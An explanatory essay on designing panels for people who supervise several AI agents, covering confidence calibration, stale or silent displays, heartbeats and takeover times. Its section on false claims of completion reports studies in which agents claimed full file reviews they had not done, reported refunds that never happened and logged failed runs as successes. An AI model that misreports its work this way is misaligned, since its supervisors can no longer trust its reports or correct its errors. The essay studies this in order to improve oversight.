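Carmakers face a similar problem with cars that drive themselves until they meet something they can't handle. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive User Interfaces*, put 59 people in a driving simulator. Some had a display showing how well the car could continue to drive itself. They took control faster when necessary than drivers without the display, even though they had spent less time looking at the road. They also trusted the car less.

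*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) tested a symbol that showed when the automation was uncertain. Drivers did other tasks while the car drove itself, with either high or low reliability. When the automation failed, the symbol increased the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit an obstacle if it kept approaching at the same speed. Drivers with the symbol also had better situation awareness and understood better that the automation could fail.

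Yet they trusted the car more, whereas the drivers in Helldin and colleagues' study trusted it less. Either change could be an improvement, because a driver who relies on the car on a clear motorway and takes over in snow might give it a higher or lower overall rating than before. A supervisor's trust in an agent should likewise rise and fall with the agent's reliability, and a single average rating cannot show whether it does.

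*Automation Transparency* (Kunze et al., 2019) also found that showing uncertainty helped drivers adjust their trust and gain situation awareness before critical moments, and that their takeovers were safer. Eye tracking showed that drivers adjusted where they looked to the level of uncertainty, as a designer would want a supervisor to do. But the display increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks. It was in the instrument cluster behind the wheel, where drivers had to keep glancing to see whether anything had changed.

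A percentage on each agent's tile would create the same difficulty. The tile could instead brighten when confidence drops below a chosen level, and show the exact figure to anyone who looks directly at it. The larger difficulty is getting the confidence figure. Researchers who run a simulator can decide when the automation will struggle and make the display match, but a designer of a panel for AI agents can't.

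### Agent transparency levels

An agent can show more than a confidence figure. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed three levels of agent transparency, based on Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The last column applies them to the agent entering invoices.

| Level | What the agent reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goal, state and current action | INVOICES, 25 OF 48 |
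| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints on it | 3 REJECTED, NO SUPPLIER NUMBER |
| 3 | The outcome it expects, and how uncertain that is | DONE BETWEEN 15:01 AND 15:11 |

Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended a preferred plan and an alternative. The preferred plan was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as a change in the commander's intentions. Participants saw level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, or all three.

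Participants made better decisions and trusted the agent more as the levels increased, with no rise in workload or response time. This seems to contradict Kunze and colleagues, whose drivers were busy with something else, but choosing a plan was these participants' main job, so they were going to read the agent's information anyway. Reasons and forecasts are therefore likely to help a supervisor who has already turned to an agent, and to burden one who is only glancing at its tile. A short warning such as "INVOICES, 6 MIN LATE" is an exception, because it calls for immediate action.

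The levels were cumulative, so the experiment doesn't show how much the uncertainty information contributed on its own. The agent was also wrong far more often than most organisations would tolerate, which gave participants good reason to read its explanations.

### Calibration

A confidence display is calibrated if steps succeed as often as it predicts. Of 100 steps shown at 90 per cent confidence, about 90 should succeed. If the steps are independent, a calibrated display will still see between 84 and 96 successes about 95 per cent of the time, so a team needs a long record to detect a small error.

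Suppose that a panel has shown confidence figures for 1,000 steps and somebody has checked every result:

| Confidence shown | Steps | Successes | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| 90% | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| 60% | 100 | 45 | 45% |

The display is overconfident at every level, by 4, 10 and 15 percentage points. The average gap, weighted by the number of steps, is 6.9 points and is called the expected calibration error. Even the 4-point gap at the top level matters, because a supervisor would expect 6 failures among the 600 steps and there were 30.

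A display can be well calibrated and still not help anyone decide which step to check. Overall, 855 of the 1,000 steps succeeded, so a panel that showed 85.5 per cent for every step would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not distinguish between them. The overconfident display is more helpful here because it puts the steps in the right order. Supervisors need a reliable ranking to decide which agent to check first, and accurate percentages to decide whether to check any of them.

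Errors that differ between agents also distort the ranking. For example, agent 2 might show 95 per cent confidence but succeed 70 per cent of the time, while agent 6 shows 80 per cent but succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A supervisor with time to check 20 steps would choose agent 6 because it shows less confidence, and would find two failures on average instead of the six they would have found by checking agent 2.

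The panel also has to make clear whether the percentage refers to a single step or the whole task. If a task takes 25 steps and any failure ruins it, 99 per cent confidence in each step means a 78 per cent chance of finishing correctly. At 90 per cent a step, the chance is 7 per cent. Agents often recover from failed steps, so the real figures would usually be better. But a supervisor who sees "90%" on a tile may well take it to describe the whole task.

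### How well agents estimate their own success

Asking the agent is the easiest way to get a confidence figure, but recent measurements suggest that it works badly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for estimates of success before, during and after a task, and the estimates were too high at every stage. Some agents that succeeded on 22 per cent of tasks predicted success on 77 per cent. Prompts that framed the assessment as a search for bugs gave the best calibration.

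In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut also found that every model they tested was overconfident. Most models' estimates still predicted better than chance which tasks they would complete, so the estimates are of some use for ranking tasks. But on tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked. On a panel, such an agent's tile could look increasingly reassuring as its work went wrong. Newer models may do better, but a team should check that on its own tasks before displaying their estimates.

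A separate model that judges the agent's steps is a better source, but it also makes mistakes. For steps as difficult as those in CUARewardBench, the panel should show a favourable verdict from even the best method as only about 82 per cent likely to be correct.

Teams can correct an agent's overconfidence by displaying how often it has succeeded when it made similar predictions. If an agent predicts a 77 per cent chance of success but succeeds 22 per cent of the time, the display would show 22 per cent. This correction requires a record of checked results, and it can become wrong as soon as the model changes or the agent starts a different kind of work. Until that record exists, a tile reading "NEW TASK, NO RECORD" would give the supervisor a better reason to check the work than a precise but unsupported figure.

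### Requiring a response

Some researchers doubt that any passive display can keep a person engaged, however accurate it is. A supervisor who has stopped looking will not see a confidence figure fall. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want systems to make people think at chosen moments. They suggest asking the supervisor to record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation and, before an important approval, to state what assumption the approval depends on. They would also track whether people request more information as the stakes rise, because a lack of questions probably means the person has stopped reviewing.

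*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found in an experiment that people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when the interface forced them to think, for example by making them decide before they saw the suggestion. Explanations alone reduced this overreliance less. However, participants rated the most effective designs lowest, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy demanding thought. An employer could require staff to use such a design, but a company that sells agents to the public has a reason to leave it out.

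Supervisors could also take back part of the work from time to time. In a follow-up to the complacency experiments, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people watch the gauges without the automation for ten minutes in the middle of a session, and these people caught more failures after it resumed. In another of the 1992 experiments, Parasuraman and colleagues switched tasks between manual and automatic control every ten minutes and found no lasting drop in performance when people took over again. A supervisor of agents might enter one batch of invoices by hand each morning, which would also show them what a normal batch looks like.

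Planted faults are another way to keep people checking. Supervisors encounter more faults, and people detect a larger share of signals when signals are more common. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who had trained with frequent signals did better later, whether signals were then frequent or rare. A training week with many planted faults might therefore help supervisors without adding interruptions during the rest of the year.

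The simplest requirement is to press a button at intervals, as train drivers do to show that they are still alert. Pressing the button can become a habit, and then it shows only that somebody is in the seat. Repeatedly approving an agent's actions can become a habit in the same way.

Such button presses may not keep people alert. In an early vigilance experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, participants watched a dial for double steps and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. As the session went on, they detected fewer double steps and reacted more slowly to the light. Another group, which had a 30-second interruption every five minutes, declined much less, but interruptions at that rate would take up 48 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

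The button did prove useful as a measurement. On average, people detected double steps best, and made the fewest false reports, when they were responding quickly to the light. A panel could use an occasional prompt in the same way. The supervisor would have to read the tile to answer a question such as how many invoices agent 1 had finished. If the answers became slower over the afternoon, that would be a sign that somebody else should take over the panel. At two minutes per interruption, a prompt every 20 minutes would take up 48 minutes of a shift, while one every two hours would take up eight.

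## When the panel is wrong, out of date or silent

A supervisor can read a tile carefully and still be wrong about the agent's work. Suppose the invoice tile shows "25 OF 48" in the dim outline that means the agent is working. The panel may have stopped updating half an hour ago, when that figure was right. The agent may be typing every amount into the wrong column, which the status rule doesn't check. Or the agent may have reported 25 invoices after entering only 19.

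The tile looks the same in all three cases, but each needs a different check. A timestamp would show that the panel had frozen, but not that the amounts were in the wrong column. Counting the invoices in the accounting system would reveal the six missing ones, but not the misplaced amounts.

### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it. The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The operators didn't realise, because an alarm system that has stopped looks the same as one with nothing to report. None of the company's software was set up to warn them that the alarms had failed.

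At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm program failed, and its software moved automatically to a backup computer. The alarm program was still frozen when it moved, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Both failures automatically paged the IT staff, who didn't tell the operators. By 15:08 the IT staff had restarted the first server, and its diagnostics showed every expected process running. But the alarm program was still frozen, and they didn't learn this until an operator told them at 15:42.

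Paper charts were also misleading. They kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid measurement, and investigators found no sign that any operator noticed. At 14:32, a neighbouring company phoned about a line that had briefly failed. Because the FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for the failure, he or she dismissed the accurate report as wrong or irrelevant.

Three high-voltage lines then failed after touching trees, the first at 15:05. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, the operators did not know the lines were out, and the blackout that followed left 50 million people without power. NERC, which oversaw the grid's reliability, warns in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) against blaming inanimate events such as the alarm failure. It traces the causes to people's decisions and failures to act, such as not keeping trees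 away from the lines.

Still, a warning that the alarms had stopped would have given the operators up to 51 minutes before the first of those lines failed. Most of the control system was still collecting valid measurements, which the operators could have checked by hand.

The restart at 15:08 shows why it isn't enough to check that a program is running. A stronger test is to send a harmless event through the whole system. A supervisor's panel could include a ninth tile for a dummy agent that fails on purpose every ten minutes. If that tile didn't turn red on schedule, something between the agents and the screen would be broken.

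### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. It ran aground near Nantucket Island the next evening with 1,509 people aboard, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) found that an antenna cable had come loose.

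About 52 minutes after departure, the ship's GPS receiver lost its satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and compass heading. The estimates did not account for wind and current, which pushed the ship off course by about half a mile an hour. The crew did not notice the error for more than 34 hours.

The receiver signaled the change with one second of chirps, like a wristwatch alarm, and then kept showing the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen in the chart room. The main console, where the officer on watch could spend most of a shift, did not visibly change. The officers knew what the letters meant and took coordinates from the receiver every hour to plot on a chart, but none of them noticed the letters until after the grounding.

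The receiver also marked its data as invalid when sending it to the autopilot. But the autopilot's maker had expected a receiver without a satellite signal to send blank fields, and had not programmed the autopilot to read the marks. The receiver could have triggered an external alarm, but the installer never connected one. The NTSB concluded that a loud, continuous alarm would have alerted the officers shortly after the ship left port.

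A supervisor's panel could lose a warning in the same way. If an agent's software sends a state that the panel's program doesn't recognise, the program might ignore the message and leave the tile unchanged. The program should instead show any unrecognised state as "unknown".

The ship's safeguards also relied on the data they were supposed to check. The autopilot compared the receiver's position with its own estimate and would have sounded an alarm if they differed by more than 200 metres, but both estimates used the same speed and compass readings, so they agreed. The hourly plots only copied the error onto paper. Loran-C, a separate system that used radio stations on land, showed the correct position when the ship ran aground, but the second officer treated it as a backup in case GPS failed.

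Even the officers' sightings depended on the display. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes, and assumed it was that buoy. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the one he expected. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain he had, later explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The captain therefore thought the report independently confirmed the display, when it was based on the display.

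Timestamps would have exposed FirstEnergy's flat charts, but not this error, because the ship's position was a fresh estimate each time. A panel should therefore show a figure's source as well as its age, for example by distinguishing "25 OF 48, AGENT'S COUNT" from "25 OF 48, IN ACCOUNTS".

### Timestamps and heartbeats

Each tile should show when the agent last produced evidence of work, not when the screen last refreshed, because a program can keep redrawing old data. It is safer to give this as a clock time than as an age. If the panel freezes, "2 MIN AGO" stays plausible all afternoon, but a supervisor who checks another clock will see that "14:18" is out of date.

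Reading eight timestamps takes effort, so software should look for missing heartbeats. Suppose each agent sends one every 10 seconds, the panel marks an agent "unknown" after three missed beats in a row, and the network loses 1 per cent of beats at random. Eight agents send 23,040 beats in an eight-hour shift, and the chance of losing any particular three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. The expected number of false "unknown" states per shift is therefore

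23,040 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.02,

or about one every 43 shifts. The table shows how the result depends on the number of missed beats required.

| Missed beats before "unknown" | False "unknown" states per shift | Average time to detect a crashed agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | 5 seconds |
| 2 | 2.3 | 15 seconds |
| 3 | 0.02 | 25 seconds |
| 4 | 0.0002 | 35 seconds |

Requiring one more missed beat before marking an agent unreachable delays detection by ten seconds but removes 99 per cent of the false states. The 25-second timeout in the draft by Gosmar and colleagues expires after two missed beats, so on this network it would wrongly mark an agent unreachable about 2.3 times a shift. Waiting for a third missed beat would prevent almost all of these errors, and a supervisor who glances at the panel every few minutes would not notice the delay.

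The calculation assumes that losses are independent, but real networks often lose several messages together. If the overall loss rate is still 1 per cent but each lost beat has a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another lost beat, the three-beat rule produces about 29 false "unknown" states a shift. A team should measure how long its network's interruptions last before choosing a threshold.

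As Grella writes, a heartbeat conveys only one bit of information, "alive". The panel therefore still needs a stall rule for agents that keep sending heartbeats after their work has stopped.

### Showing "unknown"

A panel that loses contact with an agent should not keep showing the last state it received, since people would wrongly take it to mean that all is well. It shouldn't show "failed" either, because the agent may still be working, and a supervisor who restarted it could end up with two agents paying the same invoices.

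The four states described earlier therefore need a fifth, "unknown". An unknown tile could have a dashed grey outline and text such as "INVOICES, NO SIGNAL SINCE 14:06, LAST 18 OF 48". Keeping the last known figure helps the supervisor see where to start looking, as long as the tile clearly marks it as old. If all eight tiles become unknown at once, the network or the panel has probably failed, so one alert should cover them all.

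When the panel can't reach an agent that has access to a payment system, it should trigger an alert, because the agent could be making payments that nobody can see. If the unreachable agent is tidying an address list, people can wait until they next routinely glance at the panel.

If the panel's program freezes, it can't mark anything as unknown, including its own status. One solution is a watchdog timer, a separate timer that the program has to keep resetting. If the program stops, the timer runs out and switches on a warning light that doesn't depend on the program. A clock with a moving second hand on the panel is cheaper, but the supervisor has to notice that the hand has stopped.

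### Faults the status rule misses

Even with fresh data and a working connection, a panel won't show a fault that its status rule doesn't check for. Sidekick's published rule, for instance, would keep the display green for an agent that failed three steps out of every four. A second rule may not help much if it uses the same information as the first.

Suppose two checks each miss 10 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault 1 per cent of the time. But if both checks read the same screenshot, and problems with it cause eight of every ten misses, both miss the same fault about 8 per cent of the time. The second check then adds little, as did the Royal Majesty's comparison of two estimates from the same instruments.

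NTSB recommended a method from aviation for finding such gaps, called failure modes and effects analysis. Designers go through the parts of a system, list how each could fail, and work out what would happen next. For the invoice agent's tile, the list might begin like this:

| What goes wrong | What the tile shows | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's program crashes | Its last state | Missed heartbeats |
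| The panel's program freezes | Its last state | A watchdog timer |
| The agent sends a state the panel doesn't recognise | Its previous state | A rule that shows unrecognised states as unknown |
| The agent enters amounts in the wrong column | Working | A comparison with the invoice totals |
| The agent reports invoices it never entered | Working, with a false count | A count in the accounting system |

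The analysis covers only failures somebody thinks of, and the team has to repeat it when any part changes. The NTSB made the same point about ships, because the equipment connected to a navigation system varied between installations.

### False claims of completion

Recent tests suggest that agents often describe their own work inaccurately. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five jobs reviewing sets of files, such as auditing the security of a billing service. The files were short enough for every model to process in full. The researchers didn't break any tools or pressure the agents, and they asked them to explain how they had scoped their reviews.

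A file counted as covered if the agent or one of its helper agents had seen at least one line unique to that file. By this lenient test, agents covered every file in only 32 per cent of 1,140 runs. Another AI model then sorted the incomplete reviews by whether the agent had admitted the gap, failed to mention it, or claimed to have read everything. The table shows the results for all the models combined and for three of them individually.

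| | Covered every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% |

Four out of five incomplete reviews were misleading because the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention that it hadn't. If a panel showed "finished" whenever an agent ended a review without saying it had left files unread, the agent would have covered every file in only 37 per cent of those cases.

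Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file, so the missing work affected the results. Skipping files can still be reasonable, since a targeted search may find everything important.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports on agents built on eight models that handled simulated customer-service requests. Software checked whether the final state of the system matched each request. In 45 per cent of failed airline tasks and 47 per cent of failed retail tasks, the agent said it had completed an action, such as a refund, that had not happened. These cases made up about one in ten of all airline and retail runs.

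This rate is much lower than the 55 per cent of all runs that were misleading in the file reviews. The two tests measure different things, since an agent can fix a customer's booking without reading every document but cannot honestly claim a full review without opening the files. The tests also used different models, and Advani's included older ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The rate for a supervisor's agents will depend on the task, so a team needs to measure it on its own work.

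In telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could independently check whether the fix had worked, only 3 per cent of failures involved a false claim of success. This suggests that outside verification reduces false claims, but Advani cautions that one such setting isn't enough to establish the cause.

Recording the claim in a data field does not make it more accurate. Advani also analysed records of older agents, from GPT-4o's generation, that wrote either "success" or "fail" to a database when they finished a task. Two of the four agent designs always wrote "success". The other two wrote it for 76 per cent of the failed runs that had a recorded status. A tile connected directly to that field would usually have shown a failed task as finished.

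Agents can also fail to report success. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studied agents that navigate and handle objects. One model reached its goal in 399 runs, but in 201 of them it didn't report success and mostly kept moving around instead. A panel based on its reports would still have shown "working" after the job was done. Other agents reported success without making any progress, perhaps because they misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end the task.

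### Why summaries repeat an agent's errors

Many status lines are summaries that a second model writes from the agent's messages. If the agent writes that it has reviewed all 40 files, the summary will probably be "REVIEW DONE, 40 FILES". The second model cannot correct the claim unless it is also given a record of which files the agent opened. It may even make the claim stronger, since a six-word summary could easily leave out an agent's remark that it concentrated on the main files.

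According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A subagent is a helper to which the main agent delegates part of the job. If a panel summarises what the main agent writes about its subagents, the supervisor is reading the subagents' claims at third hand. Smyth and colleagues found that agents covered more files when required to delegate, but a large majority of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

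Asking another model whether the agent succeeded isn't reliable. Advani tested how well five models could tell false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. They tended to accept confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished. A simple statistical program trained on past runs scored 0.83 on new tasks using the wording of the agents' final messages. But it needs training examples from the same kind of work, and somebody has to check and label their outcomes first.

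An agent's written reasoning is another possible source, but it may contain the same mistake. In Advani's customer-service data, the reasoning model Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate of false success, and its reasoning justified the claim of completion without verifying it. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor, so designers should not assume that written reasoning will become a better source as models improve.

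### Independent evidence

Evidence is independent if it reaches the panel without relying on the agent's account. A test result is independent if a separate program runs the test and sends the result directly to the panel, but not if the agent runs the test and reports that it passed.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's message | What the agent claims to have done | Anything the agent misstates or omits |
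| System logs | Which files the agent opened and which commands ran | Whether the agent understood the files or did the right thing |
| Test results | Whether the work passes particular checks | Faults the tests don't cover, or tests the agent has altered |
| A check of the outcome | Whether the required change exists | Unwanted changes elsewhere, or effects that appear later |

System logs are especially useful for disproving an agent's claims about its work. If the log shows that a file was never opened, the agent can't have reviewed it. But opening a file doesn't prove that the agent reviewed it, because it may have read only the first line. Software can check the log while the agent is still working, without using another model to judge the work.

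For jobs with a definite result, checking the outcome gives the strongest evidence. If the invoice agent reports 48 entries and the accounting system contains 46, the tile can show "INVOICES, 46 OF 48 FOUND". Until the check is complete, it could show "REPORTED DONE, NOT CHECKED". Showing a tick before then would break Grella's ban on invented progress.

Such checks would produce far fewer false alerts than a detector looking for rare bad steps. In Advani's retail tasks, if every successful run ended with a claim of success, about 12 per cent of all such claims would be false. Suppose a check catches 90 per cent of the false claims and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the true ones. For every 100 claims, it would raise about 13 alerts, and 86 per cent of them would be correct. About 1.4 per cent of the claims it accepted would be false.

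The supervisor also needs to see the evidence behind a tile quickly. Long and colleagues recommend pairing an overview like ParallelPilot's with easy access to the details developers need to judge the work. Selecting "46 OF 48 FOUND" could open a list of the two missing invoices, which is more useful than a longer explanation from the agent.

Open-ended work is harder to check because no database contains the right answer. The log can show that the market research agent opened the 30 sources it cites, but not that its conclusions are sound. "30 SOURCES OPENED, FINDINGS NOT CHECKED" is less reassuring than "finished", but it shows the supervisor what still needs reading.

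## From noticing a problem to intervening

When the sales report agent asks for a password, typing it takes the supervisor about ten seconds. The supervisor also has to leave their own work, recall what the agent was doing, check that the request makes sense, and find their place again afterwards. The times below are invented, but they add up to the two minutes assumed earlier for one interruption.

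| Step | What the supervisor does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | Finishes a sentence in their own work | 5 seconds |
| Open | Finds the agent and its question | 5 seconds |
| Rebuild | Recalls what the report is for and how far it has got | 40 seconds |
| Judge | Checks that the agent is on the right login page | 20 seconds |
| Act | Types the password | 10 seconds |
| Return | Gets back into their own work | 40 seconds |

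Acting takes a twelfth of the total time. A faster password box would save a few seconds at most, while halving the time spent rebuilding and returning would save 40 seconds.

### Resumption lag

Resumption lag is the time between turning back to a suspended task and making the first useful move. A supervisor experiences it twice per interruption, first with the agent's task and then with their own. *Souffleur* (2026), which presents a display for people talking to a voice assistant on the move, summarises research on why resuming is hard. The goal of a suspended task fades from memory while attention is elsewhere, and cues in the surroundings help people recall it faster. After an alert, people often take many minutes to return to what they were doing, although that time includes whatever else they do before turning back.

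People resume an interrupted task faster if they had a warning beforehand and if they rehearsed their goal before leaving it. Unlike a ringing alert, a steady amber tile allows both, because the supervisor can finish a paragraph and note the next step before turning to the agent. An agent that can predict it will soon reach a login page could give even more warning by displaying "PASSWORD NEEDED IN 5 MIN".

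The cue also has to be the right length. According to *Souffleur*, a full transcript of a voice conversation helps only someone who reads all of it, while the last few utterances contain too little. An agent's full log and its latest message have the same respective problems. A line such as "SALES REPORT, 3 OF 5 REGIONS DONE, NO PASSWORD" is shorter than the log and gives more context than the latest message. Nobody seems to have measured how much time such a line saves.

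### The out-of-the-loop problem

A cue can only remind people of what they once knew, so a supervisor who handed over the whole task in the morning may have little to recall by the afternoon. People who only watch an automated process respond to its failures more slowly than people who are controlling it. They may also not know what to do, or may have lost the skill to do it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 autopilot that compensated for a gradually failing engine and so hid the problem from the crew. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

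In their experiment, 30 students tried to eliminate boxes moving towards the centre of a screen, with ten divisions of work between person and computer. In some trials, the automation cut out three times for a minute each, leaving the student in full control. While the automation worked, students eliminated the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out.

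*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, which also tested 30 people, found the same benefit from letting the computer carry out the work. But when the automation failed, people who had not been doing the work themselves recovered less well. Supervisors of AI agents also set the goal and leave the execution to software, so the arrangement that is most productive while the agents work well may leave supervisors least prepared to take over when one fails.

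One compromise is to automate less and keep the person involved. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that few studies have tested this systematically and that their results are mixed. Ten-minute games with students are also too short to reveal much about the loss of skill, which would build up over months.

### Takeover times in cars

The best measurements of how long people need to take back control come from automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 studies, nearly all in simulators. It defines takeover time as the interval between a request to take over or a critical event and the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering.

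Average takeover times vary widely. Drivers who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. Those who had a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 9.3, so a driver two standard deviations slower than average would have needed 38. An earlier review of 25 studies that Zhang and colleagues cite found a mean of about three seconds. When drivers had three seconds to respond, they took 1.14 on average, and when they had seven, they took 3.04. Drivers therefore partly choose how long they take, since those given more time use some of the extra.

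Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already done a takeover in the experiment, and when they were alerted by sound or vibration rather than by a visual request alone or no request. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Listening tasks seem to matter less. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) cites studies in which listening tasks did not lengthen takeovers, and in *When Context Dominates* (2026) neither a conversation nor a memory task made a significant difference. A supervisor editing a spreadsheet beside a silent panel faces two of the slower conditions, a visual task and a visual-only request.

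Drivers can take over quickly but badly. *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness* (2018) describes an experiment in which drivers reacted faster with five seconds' warning than with seven but handled the takeover less well. Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers of highly automated cars need about 15 seconds to regain control, and sometimes as many as 40 to steady the car completely. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers can take much longer than average and that collisions come from these outliers.

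In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) examined 2,031 takeovers on real roads in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead as the driver assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of them, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the switch. These results show that the risk continues for a while after a person takes control. They do not show that the handover caused the danger, because drivers often step in when a situation is already getting worse.

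A driver who looks up sees the road at once, whereas a supervisor has to read about what an agent has done. The drone operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment needed 81.5 seconds on average to give a drone a solution, after they had turned to it. That time has to come out of the deadline. If a fault causes harm after three minutes and takes 80 seconds to resolve, the supervisor has only 100 seconds in which to notice it. With random glances that average one every five minutes, the chance of doing so is

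1 − e^(−100/300) ≈ 0.28,

instead of the 45 per cent calculated earlier for noticing alone.

### Calm Agent's task record

One way to shorten the rebuilding step is to store the context where the supervisor will need it. Behind each small on-screen pill, *Calm Agent* keeps a single record of the task, written as

*T* = ⟨*G*, *C*, *S*, *A*, *H*⟩.

For the sales report, the five parts might contain:

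| Part | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *G* | The goal | Report on five regions, due at 16:00 |
| *C* | Constraints from the user and the environment | June figures only, do not email it |
| *S* | The observable state | Waiting for a password since 14:05 |
| *A* | The actions available now | Enter password, pause, cancel |
| *H* | The history of the run | Three regions finished, login failed twice |

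Through the record, the user can set or revise the goal in ordinary language ("Delegate"), use an existing control such as a pause button ("Adjust"), or read the state without giving an instruction ("Check"). The agent works from the same record, so someone returning after an hour doesn't have to reconstruct the task from a conversation.

The controls are supposed to stay in place as long as they do the same thing. If a user asks for jazz instead of quiet background music, the title changes but the pause button does not move. Keeping a control the same when its effect has changed is more dangerous than moving it unnecessarily. "Cancel" might discard a draft at first but, once the agent has begun emailing suppliers, leave half of them with a message and half without. *Calm Agent* proposes that the interface should indicate when an action is no longer available, and never give an old control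 a new effect without telling the user.

The paper argues a position and illustrates it with a desktop prototype called Orvlet, but reports no user study. The prototype's examples are playing music, showing two time zones, running a countdown, counting a software project's stars and comparing two share prices. People can verify most of these at a glance, and errors in them would do little harm. A record for an agent making payments would be much harder to keep accurate.

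### Sidecar

Supervisors can also rebuild context more easily if they keep some of it while the agent works. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily about waiting for an agent to work, often for a minute or more. Nobody could predict how long a wait would last, and one person said a task might take five seconds or an hour. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes. This sometimes worked, as when one person saw the agent looking in the wrong folder, but it mostly felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work, and seven reported turning to their phones or social media.

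The researchers then built Sidecar, a side chat in the same browser tab as the agent. It reads the agent's visible reasoning and output, and lists decisions the agent made without instructions, such as its formula for how many dishes a potluck needs. It also suggests directions to explore. Users can select a decision to see the evidence for it, such as the relevant code. Sidecar cannot directly change the agent's work, so users can try out half-formed ideas there and pass them to the agent only when they choose.

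Sixteen people at a technology company each did two open-ended tasks, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short videos and half built small web tools. The typical wait lasted about 75 seconds. Participants left the agent's tab during 26 of 56 waits without Sidecar but only 7 of 63 with it. The share of waiting time they spent on other browser tabs fell from 35 to 13 per cent. These percentages probably understate distraction, because one participant kept the agent's tab open while using a phone.

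| Median rating, from 1 to 7 | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| My attention drifted away while waiting | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| I made more progress while the agent was working | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| I felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| I considered alternatives I would not have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| I spotted decisions by the AI that I had not requested | 5.0 | 6.0 |
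| I understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The first five differences were statistically significant, but the last two were not. Those two results are disappointing for a tool meant to reveal an agent's unstated decisions, although 16 people may be too few to detect a modest improvement. In interviews, however, six participants said they had discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still running. One realised that the agent was building the wrong game and stepped in before it had finished.

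People welcomed the extra mental work of thinking about the job itself, but not the work of figuring out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. One participant was comfortable thinking a single step ahead, but found that following up one suggestion just led to another. A designer without a coding background had no use for decisions about algorithms and wanted to know why the agent had picked a particular font.

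The value of staying with the agent depends on what else the person has to do. Participants had one assigned task at a time, and several shopped or texted while they waited. The supervisor with eight agents has real work on the main screen, so a tool that holds their attention on one agent could do more harm than good. Pu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the finished work, and five participants mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest.

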